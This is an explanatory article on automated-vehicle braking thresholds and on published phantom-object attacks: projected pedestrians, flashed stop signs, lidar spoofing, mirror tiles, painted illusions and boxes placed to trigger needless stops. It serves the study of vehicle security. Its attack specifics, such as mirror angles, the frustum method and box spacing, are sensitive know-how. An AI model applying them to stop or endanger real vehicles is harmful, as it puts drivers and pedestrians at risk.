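# Cautious braking and phantom-object attacks on automated vehicles

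## How does a car decide whether to brake for something it may have misread?

Automated vehicles use software to do some or all of the driving. They range from ordinary cars with driver-assistance systems, which can brake or steer while a human driver stays responsible, to driverless cars. All of them depend on sensors and on software that sometimes misinterprets the sensor readings. The vehicle may miss a person standing in the road, or it may brake for a person who is not there. Designers can let the vehicle brake on weaker evidence, so that it misses fewer people but also makes more needless stops.

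That trade-off looks good while needless stops do little harm and happen by accident, but less so once someone sets out to cause them. A phantom is an object that a vehicle perceives in a place where it does not physically exist, such as a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. How much harm a phantom can do depends on how the vehicle normally turns a sensor reading into a braking command.

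### From sensor to brake

The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 produced an unusually detailed public record of how a car makes this decision. A Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the vehicle's data and reconstructed how the software handled the encounter in the six seconds before impact.

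The car first has to detect the object. The SUV in Tempe carried a lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses, along with eight radars and eleven cameras. Camera images usually go to an object detector, a neural network that draws a box around anything resembling a pedestrian or a car and gives each box a numerical confidence score. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2022) describes the next step as a filter that keeps a box only if its score exceeds a preset threshold. Later stages never receive the other boxes. In Tempe, the radar registered the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph, but the software labelled her a vehicle.

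A single detection gives little information about where an object is going, so a tracker links detections from successive frames into one object with a speed and a heading. Tracking failed in Tempe because the software changed its label for a woman crossing the road several times, between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and discarded her tracking history each time. It then predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

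Gaps in tracking can also lead to collisions in more ordinary traffic. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the perception system lost the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds, and the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the highway-following runs ended in a collision.

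Once the software is tracking an object, it can estimate the time to collision. For two vehicles in the same lane, this is the distance between them divided by how fast the gap is closing. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online text of the US federal rule, sets the start of test runs toward a stopped car at a time to collision of 5.0 seconds, or 69 metres at 50 km/h. The estimate is harder for a walking person because the software has to guess where they will be when the car reaches them.

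*Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) gives a complete procedure for deciding when to brake. Every 0.2 seconds, the program predicts a spread of possible future positions for each tracked pedestrian and computes the fraction that overlap with the car's future positions. If that fraction exceeds 0.5, the program divides the time the car needs for braking by the time to collision. If the result exceeds 0.99, meaning the car has almost no time to spare, the program orders an emergency stop. The car therefore brakes only when there is both enough evidence of a collision and enough urgency.

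The faster a car is moving, the farther away it needs good enough evidence of an obstacle to stop in time. Feifel and colleagues calculate that emergency braking at 30 km/h takes 22 metres, allowing for 0.4 seconds of processing, a slippery road and a margin of a few metres. The braking part of that distance grows with the square of the speed, and the same formula gives about 60 metres at 60 km/h, where a pedestrian covers far fewer pixels than at 22 metres.

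In Tempe, the software determined that the woman was in the SUV's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding her already required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. The software then delayed braking for one more second. Uber's engineers had built in this delay, which they called action suppression, because they worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. It gave the system time to verify the hazard and the human operator time to take over. The operator, whose eyes had been on the centre console until about a second before impact, did not brake. After the delay, with the SUV still travelling at about 39 mph, the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake fully just to soften a collision.

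### Emergency brakes, cruise control and driverless planners

The same SUV also had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. NTSB reports that Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk and found that AEB would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it overstates how well AEB would have performed.

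AEB brakes abruptly in the last seconds before a crash, so an activation frightens the occupants and may cause a collision from behind. According to *Vision Zero* (2019), manufacturers therefore tune AEB to an extremely small rate of false activations and accept more missed vehicles. The human driver is still there to handle what the system misses. Both errors remain problems. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 press release from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, reports that current systems struggle at high speed and in low light, and asks for data on needless braking.

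Under the federal definition in the eCFR, adaptive cruise control uses the engine, power train and service brakes to follow a lead vehicle at a gap the driver has chosen. It adjusts speed constantly, mostly by small amounts. A false target usually slows the car somewhat and irritates the driver, who can override the system with the accelerator.

In a driverless car, the planner, the software that chooses path and speed, cannot leave doubtful cases to a driver, so it has to respond to weaker evidence than AEB does. It can also respond earlier and with less force. Some designs add an emergency brake as a backup to the planner. The one in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) generally waits until several consecutive scans show an urgent threat, to keep false alarms low. In simulated crossings, it braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable collisions,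 about 76%, and in 1.12% of the trials that called for no braking. That 76% would be a poor record for a car's only brake, but this design relies on the main driving system to have already dealt with anyone who stays visible for several scans.

A conservative planner slows or stops the car whenever it cannot rule out a hazard. This can cause needless stops even when detection is perfect, because the planner may brake for a real person who then stays on the kerb. *HABIT* (2025), a benchmark that uses simulated traffic, measures this overcaution as the share of braking events in which no pedestrian crossed.

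### Two errors, one threshold

A false positive occurs when the system reports an object that is not there, or treats a harmless one as a hazard. A false negative, or missed detection, occurs when it fails to report a real hazard. Among false positives, Feifel and colleagues distinguish badly placed bounding boxes around real people from "ghost detections", which do not correspond to any pedestrian. They argue that ghost detections disrupt driving most.

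A trained detector tends to give real pedestrians high scores and shadows or signposts low ones, but the two ranges overlap. Lowering the threshold for reporting a pedestrian makes the system report more of the real pedestrians but also more of the shadows. Each threshold therefore has a detection rate (the share of real pedestrians that the system reports) and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it reports as pedestrians). Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from reporting nothing to reporting everything. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, but engineers need a better detector or additional sensors to raise the curve itself.

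An image has no natural number of "harmless cases", so researchers in pedestrian detection usually count false positives per image instead. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) measured the trade-off between missed objects and false alarms for YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, without retraining it. With a threshold set on clear days, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Lowering the threshold brought night-time misses back to their target of 20%, but the detector then produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. In a separate collection of bad-weather photographs, meeting the same target produced only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

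A car would not brake 117 times for such an image, because the count covers the whole picture, including areas far from the car's path, and tracking would remove many boxes that appear in one frame and vanish in the next. But the later stages still have to sort the boxes, and a lower threshold gives them many more false ones. Even with the minimum score lowered to 0.001, the detector never found 11% to 18% of the objects.

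### Pricing the errors

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, choose where on the curve a vehicle should operate by assigning a cost to each error and taking the action with the lower expected cost. Their rule uses the probability of a collision. For an object directly in the car's path, which the car will hit unless it brakes, this equals the probability that the object is real. Let p be this probability, C_FP the cost of a false stop and C_FN the cost of a missed pedestrian, and let correct decisions cost nothing.

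If the car brakes, it makes an error only when the object is not real, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it drives on, it makes an error only when the object is real, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Braking is cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

and solving for p gives the braking threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The threshold for braking depends only on how many times worse a missed object is than a false stop. If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), and the car should brake for anything with more than a 1% chance of being real. At a ratio of 999, the threshold falls to 0.1%. A car following this rule will then stop for an object with a 0.2% chance of being real, although 499 of every 500 such stops are needless. Motro and colleagues use a ratio of 10 as an illustration, which puts the threshold at about 9%.

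The evidence threshold of 0.5 in the occlusion study looks odd, because it minimises expected harm only if hitting a pedestrian is as bad as stopping for nothing. Early in the approach, waiting does little harm, since the program reconsiders every 0.2 seconds and the car can still brake later on better evidence. But at the last moment when braking still works, the one-shot rule applies in full, and the program would not brake for a pedestrian with a 30% chance of being hit.

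### What p depends on

The probability p depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is how often a possible pedestrian in this kind of place turns out to be one. If a hypothetical detector reports 95% of real pedestrians and 1% of harmless objects, then by Bayes' rule a report multiplies the odds that the object is a pedestrian by 95. The table shows the result for different base rates.

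| Base rate of real pedestrians | p after a report | Brake at the 1% threshold? | Brake at the 0.1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | No | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% | No | No |

The same report can therefore justify stopping beside a busy crossing but not on an empty motorway. The table also shows how most of a system's braking can be needless even when its false-alarm rate is only 1%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, more than nine in ten of its reports are false.

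The car can safely skip this work and compare the detector's confidence score directly with the 1% threshold only if the score is calibrated, so that, for example, one in ten detections with a score of 0.1 is real. A good ROC curve does not guarantee calibration. Squaring every score would leave the ROC curve unchanged, because the detections would stay in the same order, but a score of 0.1 would become 0.01 and the car would brake for a different set of objects.

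Taylor and colleagues tested how well calibration holds outside the conditions that produced it. They fitted a statistical model to 3.34 million detections to turn the detector's raw outputs into probabilities. On other images from the same collection, the probabilities were off by 0.11 percentage points on average. In fog images from the bad-weather collection, 17% of the detections with a calibrated probability near 9.1% were real. A car should brake above 9.1% if failing to brake for a real object is 10 times as bad as a false stop. If it drove on for an object just below that threshold in fog, the expected harm would equal 1.7 false stops (10 × 0.17), against 0.83 for braking.

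Low thresholds leave even less room for such errors. Motro and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using an estimate can reach the estimation error multiplied by the sum of the two losses. With a loss of 99 for failing to brake for a real object and 1 for a false stop, an error of one percentage point can add as much loss per decision as one false stop. If the true probability is 2% and the estimate is just under 1%, the car drives on at an expected loss of 1.98, when braking would have had an expected loss of 0.98. Calibration is also slow to check at low probabilities. At a probability of 0.1%, it takes about 100,000 labelled detections to collect 100 real objects.

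More data and better models can reduce these errors if they arise by chance, as the braking rule assumes. The rule takes p from frequencies in past traffic, where nobody was trying to fool the car. But an attacker with a projector can choose the road, the time and which car is following behind. If the projected figure looks enough like a pedestrian, the detector gives it the same score that real pedestrians received in the calibration data, so p is high and the rule makes the car stop. With a threshold of 0.1%, set to protect real pedestrians, a much poorer likeness may be enough.

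## What happens when someone shows the car an object that is not there?

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel, showed pictures of pedestrians and road signs to a Tesla Model X and to a Mobileye 630, a camera-based warning device that attaches to an ordinary car. Their paper, *Phantom of the ADAS* (advanced driver-assistance system), reports that the Tesla braked for a projected pedestrian and stopped for a stop sign that appeared in an advertisement for half a second. The Mobileye device gave false notifications.

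### A projected pedestrian and a half-second stop sign

For the pedestrian test, the group got permission to close a road and projected the figure of a person onto its surface. A Model X with Tesla's HW2.5 computer drove towards the figure with its cruise control set at 18 mph (29 km/h). The car detected an obstacle and braked automatically, slowing to 14 mph (23 km/h). This mild reaction looks more like adaptive cruise control slowing behind a target than like AEB.

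The group imagined an attacker mounting a portable projector on a drone, but did not fly a drone itself because local rules prohibit them near roads.

The stop-sign test used a Model X with the newer HW3 computer on a closed campus road. The group inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of an ordinary advertisement for 500 milliseconds and played the advertisement on a 42-inch television, which stood in for a hacked digital billboard. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, recognised the sign and stopped the car in the middle of the road. The dashboard displayed the sign, so the car was probably not stopping for the television itself.

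A stop sign is in some ways easier to fake than a pedestrian. Radar or lidar can check whether there is something solid in the car's path, but a car has to stop for a sign even when the road ahead is empty. To expose a fake sign, another sensor would have to establish that there is no metal plate where the camera detects one.

To find out how briefly a phantom could appear and still be detected, the group made 24 videos of a stop sign for a projector that shows 24 frames a second. The sign lasted one frame (41 milliseconds) in the shortest version and one second in the longest. In each video, the sign appeared at every possible point within the second, in case the timing mattered. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames.

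This result comes from favourable conditions, with a white projection screen two metres in front of the car. A sign on a distant billboard would look smaller and be harder to distinguish from its surroundings. The design also included fewer trials of longer displays, because a longer appearance has fewer possible starting points. The one-frame video contained 24 appearances and the one-second video only one. The videos with display times above ten frames contained 105 appearances in total, which is enough to show that the car rarely missed such signs but not enough to compare one display time with another.

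A phantom could fool the Mobileye device in less time, an eighth of a second, according to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a WIRED article reposted by Ben Gurion University. But the consequences were smaller, because the device cannot brake. *MobilBye* (2019), an earlier paper on deceiving the camera of the 630 PRO model, classes the device as Level 0 automation, meaning that it alerts a driver who does all the driving. A projected road sign made the device report the wrong speed limit.

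All of this evidence is about old products. The International Association for Cryptologic Research posted the abstract of the group's first version in January 2020, with results for the HW2.5 car and the Mobileye 630 PRO (IACR, 2020), and the HW3 results followed that October. Tesla has had six years to change its software since then, so the 416-millisecond figure can't be assumed to hold for a car on sale in 2026.

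Later work on production systems suggests that such results do not transfer well even between products of the same period. daily.dev, a news aggregator, summarises 2025 research that tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign recognition. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but the results did not generalise. The researchers point to "spatial memorization", a design in which the system remembers a sign by its location. Such a car might keep obeying a phantom sign after the image disappeared, in which case the display time that fools one model would be a poor guide to the next.

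### A picture on the road surface

Sunlight washes out a projected image by day, and at close range the car's own headlights obscure its details. To avoid this, Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *PHANTOM*, propose printing or painting an anamorphic image, a distorted picture on a flat surface that looks like a solid object from one particular viewpoint. To a camera on an approaching car, the picture would look like another car. People who see it from elsewhere would take it for road markings.

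Shuvo and Hossain tested the image only in simulation. They placed it on a road in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and drove a car over it at 20 to 50 mph. They counted a frame as a success only if the detector reported the false object with a score above 80%. The illusion began to work within about 10 metres, and by 7 metres it succeeded in every frame at every speed. They had tuned the image on one detector, YOLOv2, but it also worked on four others. RetinaNet was the most resistant, and the illusion did not fully succeed against it until 6 metres.

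The image worked somewhat better in sunshine than at night or in rain. Shuvo and Hossain summarise its performance between 3 and 9 metres on a scale where 1 would mean success in every frame at every distance. It scored 0.71 in sunshine, 0.63 at night and 0.56 in rain.

The short range limits what the attack can do, though it also makes any braking more abrupt. At 30 to 40 mph, a car reaches a picture 8 metres ahead in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds. Feifel and colleagues calculate that emergency braking takes 22 metres even from 30 km/h, so the car would brake hard but still roll over the picture. This is an inference, because the published success rates measure detections, not stops. Shuvo and Hossain also simulated a network in which deceived cars broadcast false emergency warnings. The extra network traffic raised the peak age of the information cars held about one another by 68% to 89%.

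### Weak evidence or a confident mistake?

The Model X in the projection test had cameras, a forward radar and ultrasonic sensors. It braked for a projected pedestrian, which could only have been detected by the cameras because a projection has no body to return a radar signal.

Ben Nassi, who led the work, explained this to WIRED as a "better safe than sorry" policy, in which Tesla lets the camera alone trigger a reaction because another sensor may have missed a real hazard. Nassi said that a system that ignored everything the other sensors failed to confirm would probably have some accidents, and that "mitigating phantoms comes with a price". The phantom attack would then be a direct result of caution, since the rule that protects a pedestrian the radar misses also makes the car brake for a picture.

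The group's analysis of object detectors suggests another cause. A detector matches features such as outlines, edges and colours, and a good projection of a person has the same features as a person. Its training images included no projections labelled as fake. Without GhostBusters, the group's software for telling phantoms from real signs, its phantom signs fooled seven published road-sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time. Detectors of this kind may well give a phantom a high score, as the ones in Shuvo and Hossain's simulator did, and a car doesn't need a low threshold to brake at a score above 80%.

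These explanations call for different remedies. If the Tesla braked on weak evidence, a higher braking threshold would have prevented the false stop, but the car would then fail to brake for more real pedestrians. If its software assigned a near-certain probability to a pedestrian, a higher threshold would have carried the same risk to real pedestrians without stopping the attack. Conservative planning is at fault only in the first case. The second is a perception error, and a bolder planner using the same detector would also have braked.

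The more often a radar misses real pedestrians, the weaker its failure to detect one is as evidence that the camera is wrong. Suppose that the camera alone puts the probability of a pedestrian at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and that the radar never detects anything when the camera is wrong. If the radar misses 30% of real pedestrians and detects nothing, the odds are multiplied by 0.3 and fall to 2.7 to 1, or 73%. A car with a braking threshold of 50% would still brake. If the radar misses only 1% of real pedestrians, the odds fall to 0.09 to 1, or about 8%, and a car that still brakes is doing so on weak evidence, perhaps by design.

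| Share of real pedestrians that the radar misses | Probability of a pedestrian after the radar reports nothing | Brake at a 50% threshold? | Brake at a 1% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | 8% | No | Yes |

Nassi and colleagues could observe the dashboard and the brakes, but neither shows the probability on which the car acted, so the "yes" entries in the table could reflect different probabilities. Their display-time results do not reveal the probability either, because a car that needs 0.4 seconds to respond may be accumulating evidence until it crosses a threshold, or it may be waiting for the object to persist for a fixed number of frames. "Better safe than sorry" therefore remains a plausible guess about Tesla's design, and testing it would require the car's internal scores.

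Tesla did not dispute the results in its reply to the researchers. It said that Autopilot is for attentive drivers who have their hands on the wheel and are ready to take over. A driver can cancel a false stop, but only after noticing it, and won't know why the car is braking when the cause is a picture shown for half a second in the corner of an advertisement.

### Laser pulses in place of light for a camera

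Charlie Miller, then the lead security architect for autonomous vehicles at Cruise, told WIRED that the attack would have failed on most truly autonomous cars. Those cars carry lidar, which measures the same distance to a billboard whatever picture it shows. This is a good objection for flat pictures of solid objects, but it does not cover attacks on the lidar itself.

A lidar relies on the timing of its pulses, so an attacker can make it record a point where there is nothing by shining a suitably timed pulse into the sensor. Enough of these points in the right arrangement may look like a car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tested whether the detection software in Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, would detect false points as an object. They attacked a lidar indoors, then added the false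 points to scans that Baidu's team had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California.

At first, Apollo's software reported no obstacle for any of the false points as recorded, and trying different shapes did not help. The attack began to work when the researchers used knowledge of Apollo's detection model to optimise the arrangement of the points. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) report in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that this method succeeded about 75% of the time against Apollo 2.5, where success meant that the false vehicle's confidence score exceeded the default threshold. The experiment did not involve a moving car or brakes.

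Adding a camera can defeat the simple form of this attack. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, placed false lidar points in recorded scenes regardless of what the camera images showed. Fewer than 1% of these phantoms succeeded against some of the algorithms that combine data from both sensors, because the camera image showed no matching object there.

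The researchers then found a way to make false lidar points consistent with the camera image without touching the camera. A camera measures an object's direction much more accurately than its distance. When it detects a car, the car could be anywhere inside a widening wedge of space in front of the lens, called a frustum. If the attacker puts false lidar points inside that wedge but closer than the real car, the camera's correct detection of the real car appears to confirm them. The system may then place the car much nearer than it is, and brake.

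All eight algorithms in the study were vulnerable to this frustum attack, including the five that used both sensors. The attacker needed less precision than before, because a random cloud of points worked about as well as points in the outline of a car. The attacker also needed no knowledge of the model. Hallyburton and colleagues ran more than 75 million attack scenarios, nearly all on recorded data. They also used real equipment to show that the false points could be placed as required, and a simulator to trace the effects through to Apollo's driving decisions.

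Lidars have changed since the early attacks. Of the nine models that *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares, five of the six newer ones vary the timing of their pulses at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to send a false pulse at the right moment. None of the three first-generation sensors does this. Some recent lidars also use fingerprinting, which means they send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject returns whose gap does not match.

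Attackers' equipment has improved as well. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* describes a device that Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built in 2025. It follows a moving car's lidar and aims at it automatically from up to 110 metres. Their most striking result, a success rate of at least 96% against a car at 60 km/h, is for a hiding attack, which erased the lidar points of a real pedestrian beside the road. In the injection test on an automated vehicle, they projected a "ghost wall" into the lidar of a small vehicle travelling at no more than 15 km/h. The vehicle ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and carried a first-generation lidar from 2017. The 96% is therefore not the chance of stopping a modern car with a phantom.

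### A mirror in front of a real automated vehicle

A mirror can create a lidar phantom without a laser or electronics. When a lidar pulse hits the mirror, it bounces to another surface and returns by the same path. The lidar calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records the surface as being behind the mirror, at a distance equal to the two legs of the outward path added together. If the mirror is 5 metres from the lidar and reflects a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a wall 9 metres away, possibly in the middle of an open road.

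In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tried using mirrors to make a self-driving Kia Soul running Autoware detect an object that was not there. The mirror tiles cost about $60 in total. Randomizing the timing of the lidar's pulses or fingerprinting them should offer little protection, because the mirrors reflect the lidar's own pulses.

Unlike the Tesla testers, the researchers could inspect the driving software and see how it classified the phantom. With two tiles, the detector registered an object with low confidence and labeled it "UNKNOWN". With four, it identified a car with 65% confidence, and with six, a car with 74%. The later stages of the software treated even the "UNKNOWN" object as an obstacle.

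Both explanations of the Tesla's behaviour therefore have a counterpart within one vehicle. Treating an unidentified, low-confidence object as an obstacle is conservative planning, and a stricter planner could ignore it. But if the attacker adds four more tiles, for a total of six, the vehicle detects a car with 74% confidence, and a planner that ignored detections at that level would presumably ignore many real cars too.

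For the tests of braking, the team used all six tiles and let the vehicle drive itself towards a turn at 8 km/h, with a safety driver on board. In every successful attack the planner ordered a stop for the phantom. How it stopped depended on the angle of the mirrors:

- At 30°, the phantom appeared only when the vehicle was within a few metres and had nearly reached the middle of the turn. The planner ordered an immediate emergency stop, with a very sudden onset of braking.
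- At 45°, the phantom appeared as the vehicle entered the turn. The vehicle slowed briefly and then stopped partway round.
- At 60°, the phantom appeared well before the turn, and the vehicle stopped on the approach.

The attacker can thus choose between an early stop and a late, violent one. An early stop gives drivers behind more time to react, while a phantom that appears late resembles a person stepping out from behind a parked van, when the planner has the least time to check. The planner did not malfunction, and Yahia and colleagues observe that it carried out a logical defensive manoeuvre in response to the sensor data.

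In the 60° case, the paper's text describes a high-confidence obstacle, but the picture of the software's display shows an object labeled "UNKNOWN". This discrepancy matters because a full stop for an "UNKNOWN" object would be the clearest sign in the experiment that the planner brakes on weak evidence.

The rear-end crash in the paper happened only in simulation. The simulated car braked from just over 25 km/h to a standstill in about one second, and the car behind, which followed a simple rule for keeping its distance, ran into it. The physical tests used one family of lidar in clear, dry weather. The detector relied on lidar alone, so it had no camera data to check the phantom against.

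The same equipment could also hide a real object. In tests with a stationary vehicle, a mirror in front of a traffic cone removed the cone from the lidar data at every angle the team tried, and the software marked the space as free.

### False evidence for two sensors at once

A mirror phantom appears only to the lidar, and a projected pedestrian only to the camera. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (April 2026) asked what would happen if an attacker made both sensors report the same false object in the same place. The attacker would use an infrared projector for the camera and a laser or electromagnetic device for the lidar.

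Khan and Hasan tested phantom objects only in edited recordings. They took 400 scenes from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings, and inserted a phantom pedestrian into 200 and a phantom vehicle into the other 200, at distances of 20 to 40 metres. Each phantom consisted of a patch in the camera image and a matching cluster of lidar points. A detection system based on a model called PointPillars then processed the edited scenes. An attack counted as successful if the system detected the right kind of object in the intended place with a score above 0.5.

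| Phantom | Successes | Success rate | Mean score of successes | Median score of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 176 of 200 | 88.0% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Pedestrian | 166 of 200 | 83.0% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both | 342 of 400 | 85.5% | 0.66 | not reported |

Khan and Hasan call these scores alarmingly high. That is fair for the vehicles, but the pedestrian mean of 0.56 is close to the lowest value possible, because the averages leave out every phantom that scored 0.5 or less. Khan and Hasan also mention a strong peak around 0.7 in the pedestrian scores, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. If the mean and the median are both 0.56 and no score is below 0.5, no more than about a quarter of the scores can have reached 0.7.

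This makes the pedestrian phantoms sensitive to the threshold. Half of the successful ones scored 0.56 or less, so raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56 would have cut their success rate from 83% to roughly 42%. The vehicle phantoms would have needed a threshold of about 0.79 for a similar reduction. However, a stricter threshold would also reject any real pedestrians who score between 0.50 and 0.56. Khan and Hasan attribute the lower scores of their pedestrian phantoms to people being small and returning few lidar points, which applies equally to real pedestrians. The paper gives no scores for real pedestrians, and the scores it does give are not calibrated.

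It is also unclear how much the camera contributed. PointPillars is a lidar detector, and Hallyburton and colleagues classify it as one. Khan and Hasan describe a system that attaches image features to the lidar points before PointPillars processes them, but they report no comparison run in which only the lidar points were false. Agreement between the two sensors may therefore account for little of the 85.5%. The frustum attack is better evidence that fusion can fail when false lidar points are consistent with the camera image, because that study also measured how poorly the attack worked with inconsistent points.

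Carrying out the attack physically would be harder than editing files. The attacker would have to estimate the relative positions of the camera and lidar, keep both false signals on the same spot while the car moves, and deliver them within the same processing cycle. KITTI's lidar completes a scan about every 100 milliseconds. Sunlight would also weaken the infrared image. Khan and Hasan acknowledge these gaps and leave the hardware to future work. Their experiment tested only detection and did not include frame-to-frame tracking, a planner or brakes.

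### What each attack requires

The attacks differ in what an attacker needs to carry them out, but their success rates cannot be compared because the studies define success differently.

| Attack | Equipment | Distance | Duration | Traces at the scene | Evidence on a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected pedestrian (Nassi and colleagues) | Portable projector | On the road ahead of the car | As long as the attacker projects it | None | Tesla HW2.5 slowed from 18 to 14 mph |
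| Stop sign in an advertisement (Nassi and colleagues) | Control of a roadside screen | Within sight of the screen | 0.5 seconds | None | Tesla HW3 stopped on a closed road |
| Laser injection into lidar (Cao and colleagues; Sato and colleagues) | Laser device with precise timing; aiming system for moving cars | Indoors in 2019; device range up to 110 m in 2025 | As long as the laser stays on target | None once the device has gone | Ghost-wall test at no more than 15 km/h |
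| Mirrors (Yahia and colleagues) | Tiles for about $60 | From a few metres to the approach to a turn | While the vehicle is at a suitable angle | The mirrors, until someone removes them | Kia Soul with Autoware stopped at 8 km/h |
| Anamorphic road image (Shuvo and Hossain) | Printed decal or paint | Within about 10 m | About half a second at 30 to 40 mph | The image | None; simulator only |
| Camera and lidar together (Khan and Hasan) | Infrared projector and lidar injector, neither built | Phantom 20 to 40 m ahead | Single recorded scenes | None from the light or the injected signals | None; edited recordings only |

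The attacks with the best evidence are also the cheapest. Attacks using a projector, a television and some mirrors made real vehicles brake, whereas the elaborate attack on two sensors exists only as edited files. This may be partly because cheap attacks are easier to test, but manufacturers still cannot wait for sophisticated attackers before taking phantoms seriously. However, the vehicles braked at low speed on closed roads or in a car park. None of these experiments shows a phantom stopping a car in fast traffic, where the object has to be convincing from much farther away.

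Projector attacks are hard to count because they leave no trace at the scene. Investigators can find a mirror or a painted road afterwards, but a projected figure disappears when the projector is switched off. The driver can report only that the car braked for nothing, as it would in an ordinary false positive. The car's cameras will have recorded the figure, but that helps only if the manufacturer keeps the frames and somebody examines them. Otherwise a successful attack is recorded as an accidental false alarm, and engineers who use those records to set a braking threshold will treat it as a random error.

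## Can a cautious planner be stopped even when it sees everything correctly?

A planner can stop for a real object that it has detected correctly and that is not in its way, such as a cardboard box beside the road. An attacker may therefore not need to put false objects into the sensor data, as phantom attacks do. Stopping for the box is also a false positive, because the system treats a harmless object as a hazard. A second sensor would not help, because it would only confirm that the box exists. A higher braking threshold would not help either, because the probability that the object is real is already close to 1.

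In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases, which they call semantic denial-of-service vulnerabilities, in the planners of two open-source driving systems, Apollo and Autoware. In computer security, a denial-of-service attack makes a system unusable without necessarily breaking into it. Here, the attacker leaves ordinary objects near the road, and the car stops or gives up a manoeuvre it needs to complete its trip. The researchers expected overcaution to be common because a single fatal crash can ruin a company's reputation or put it out of business.

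### Deciding which stops are needless

A collision is clearly a failure, but a stop is often correct, such as when somebody puts a box in the middle of the lane. The group therefore needed a way to tell needless stops from sensible ones, and wrote rules it calls planning invariants. Each invariant names a driving situation, limits where objects may be and how they may move, and states what the car should keep doing as long as every object stays within those limits.

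The lane-following invariant applies when stationary objects are entirely outside the lane, pedestrians are off the road, and other vehicles are either following behind or keeping to their own lanes with no sign of moving over. Under these conditions the car should keep driving, and a planner that stops violates the invariant. The group based these limits on common driving norms, such as those in a driver's handbook.

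PlanFuzz, the group's testing program, adds objects to simulated scenes and searches for violations. It gives the planner the true position, size and type of every object, which rules out perception errors as the cause of a stop. It places objects at random, moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted position, and measures how close the planner's code came to ordering a stop. It then keeps the arrangements that came closest and varies them. A box that leaves the car slightly less room therefore counts as progress, even if the car does not stop. Starting from scenes in which it had already succeeded, PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a vulnerability. A general-purpose testing tool found none in 24 hours.

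### An empty lane that counts as blocked

To check whether a lane has room for the car, Apollo 5.0 starts with the full width between the lane's edges. It then keeps a buffer of 0.4 metres clear beside every stationary object, and compares the remaining width with the width of the car, which is set to 2.11 metres. The narrowest urban lanes are 2.7 metres wide. If a box stands just outside each edge of such a lane, the remaining width is

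2.7 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.9 metres.

This is less than 2.11 metres, so Apollo treats the lane as blocked even though it is empty. On a single-lane road, the car then stops permanently. This happens even when the boxes are offset by up to 5 metres along the road.

The attack works only if the boxes stand within about 10 cm of the lane's edges, because moving both out by that much gives the car the 21 cm it lacks. In a lane wider than 2.91 metres (2.11 + 0.8), objects outside the lane cannot block the car. Highway lanes are typically 3.6 metres wide, so this is a weakness on narrow streets.

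Apollo's caution also has some justification. A car 2.11 metres wide in the middle of a 2.7-metre lane would pass each box with about 30 cm to spare. Apollo requires 40 cm and treats anything tighter as impassable, though many human drivers would slow down and go through.

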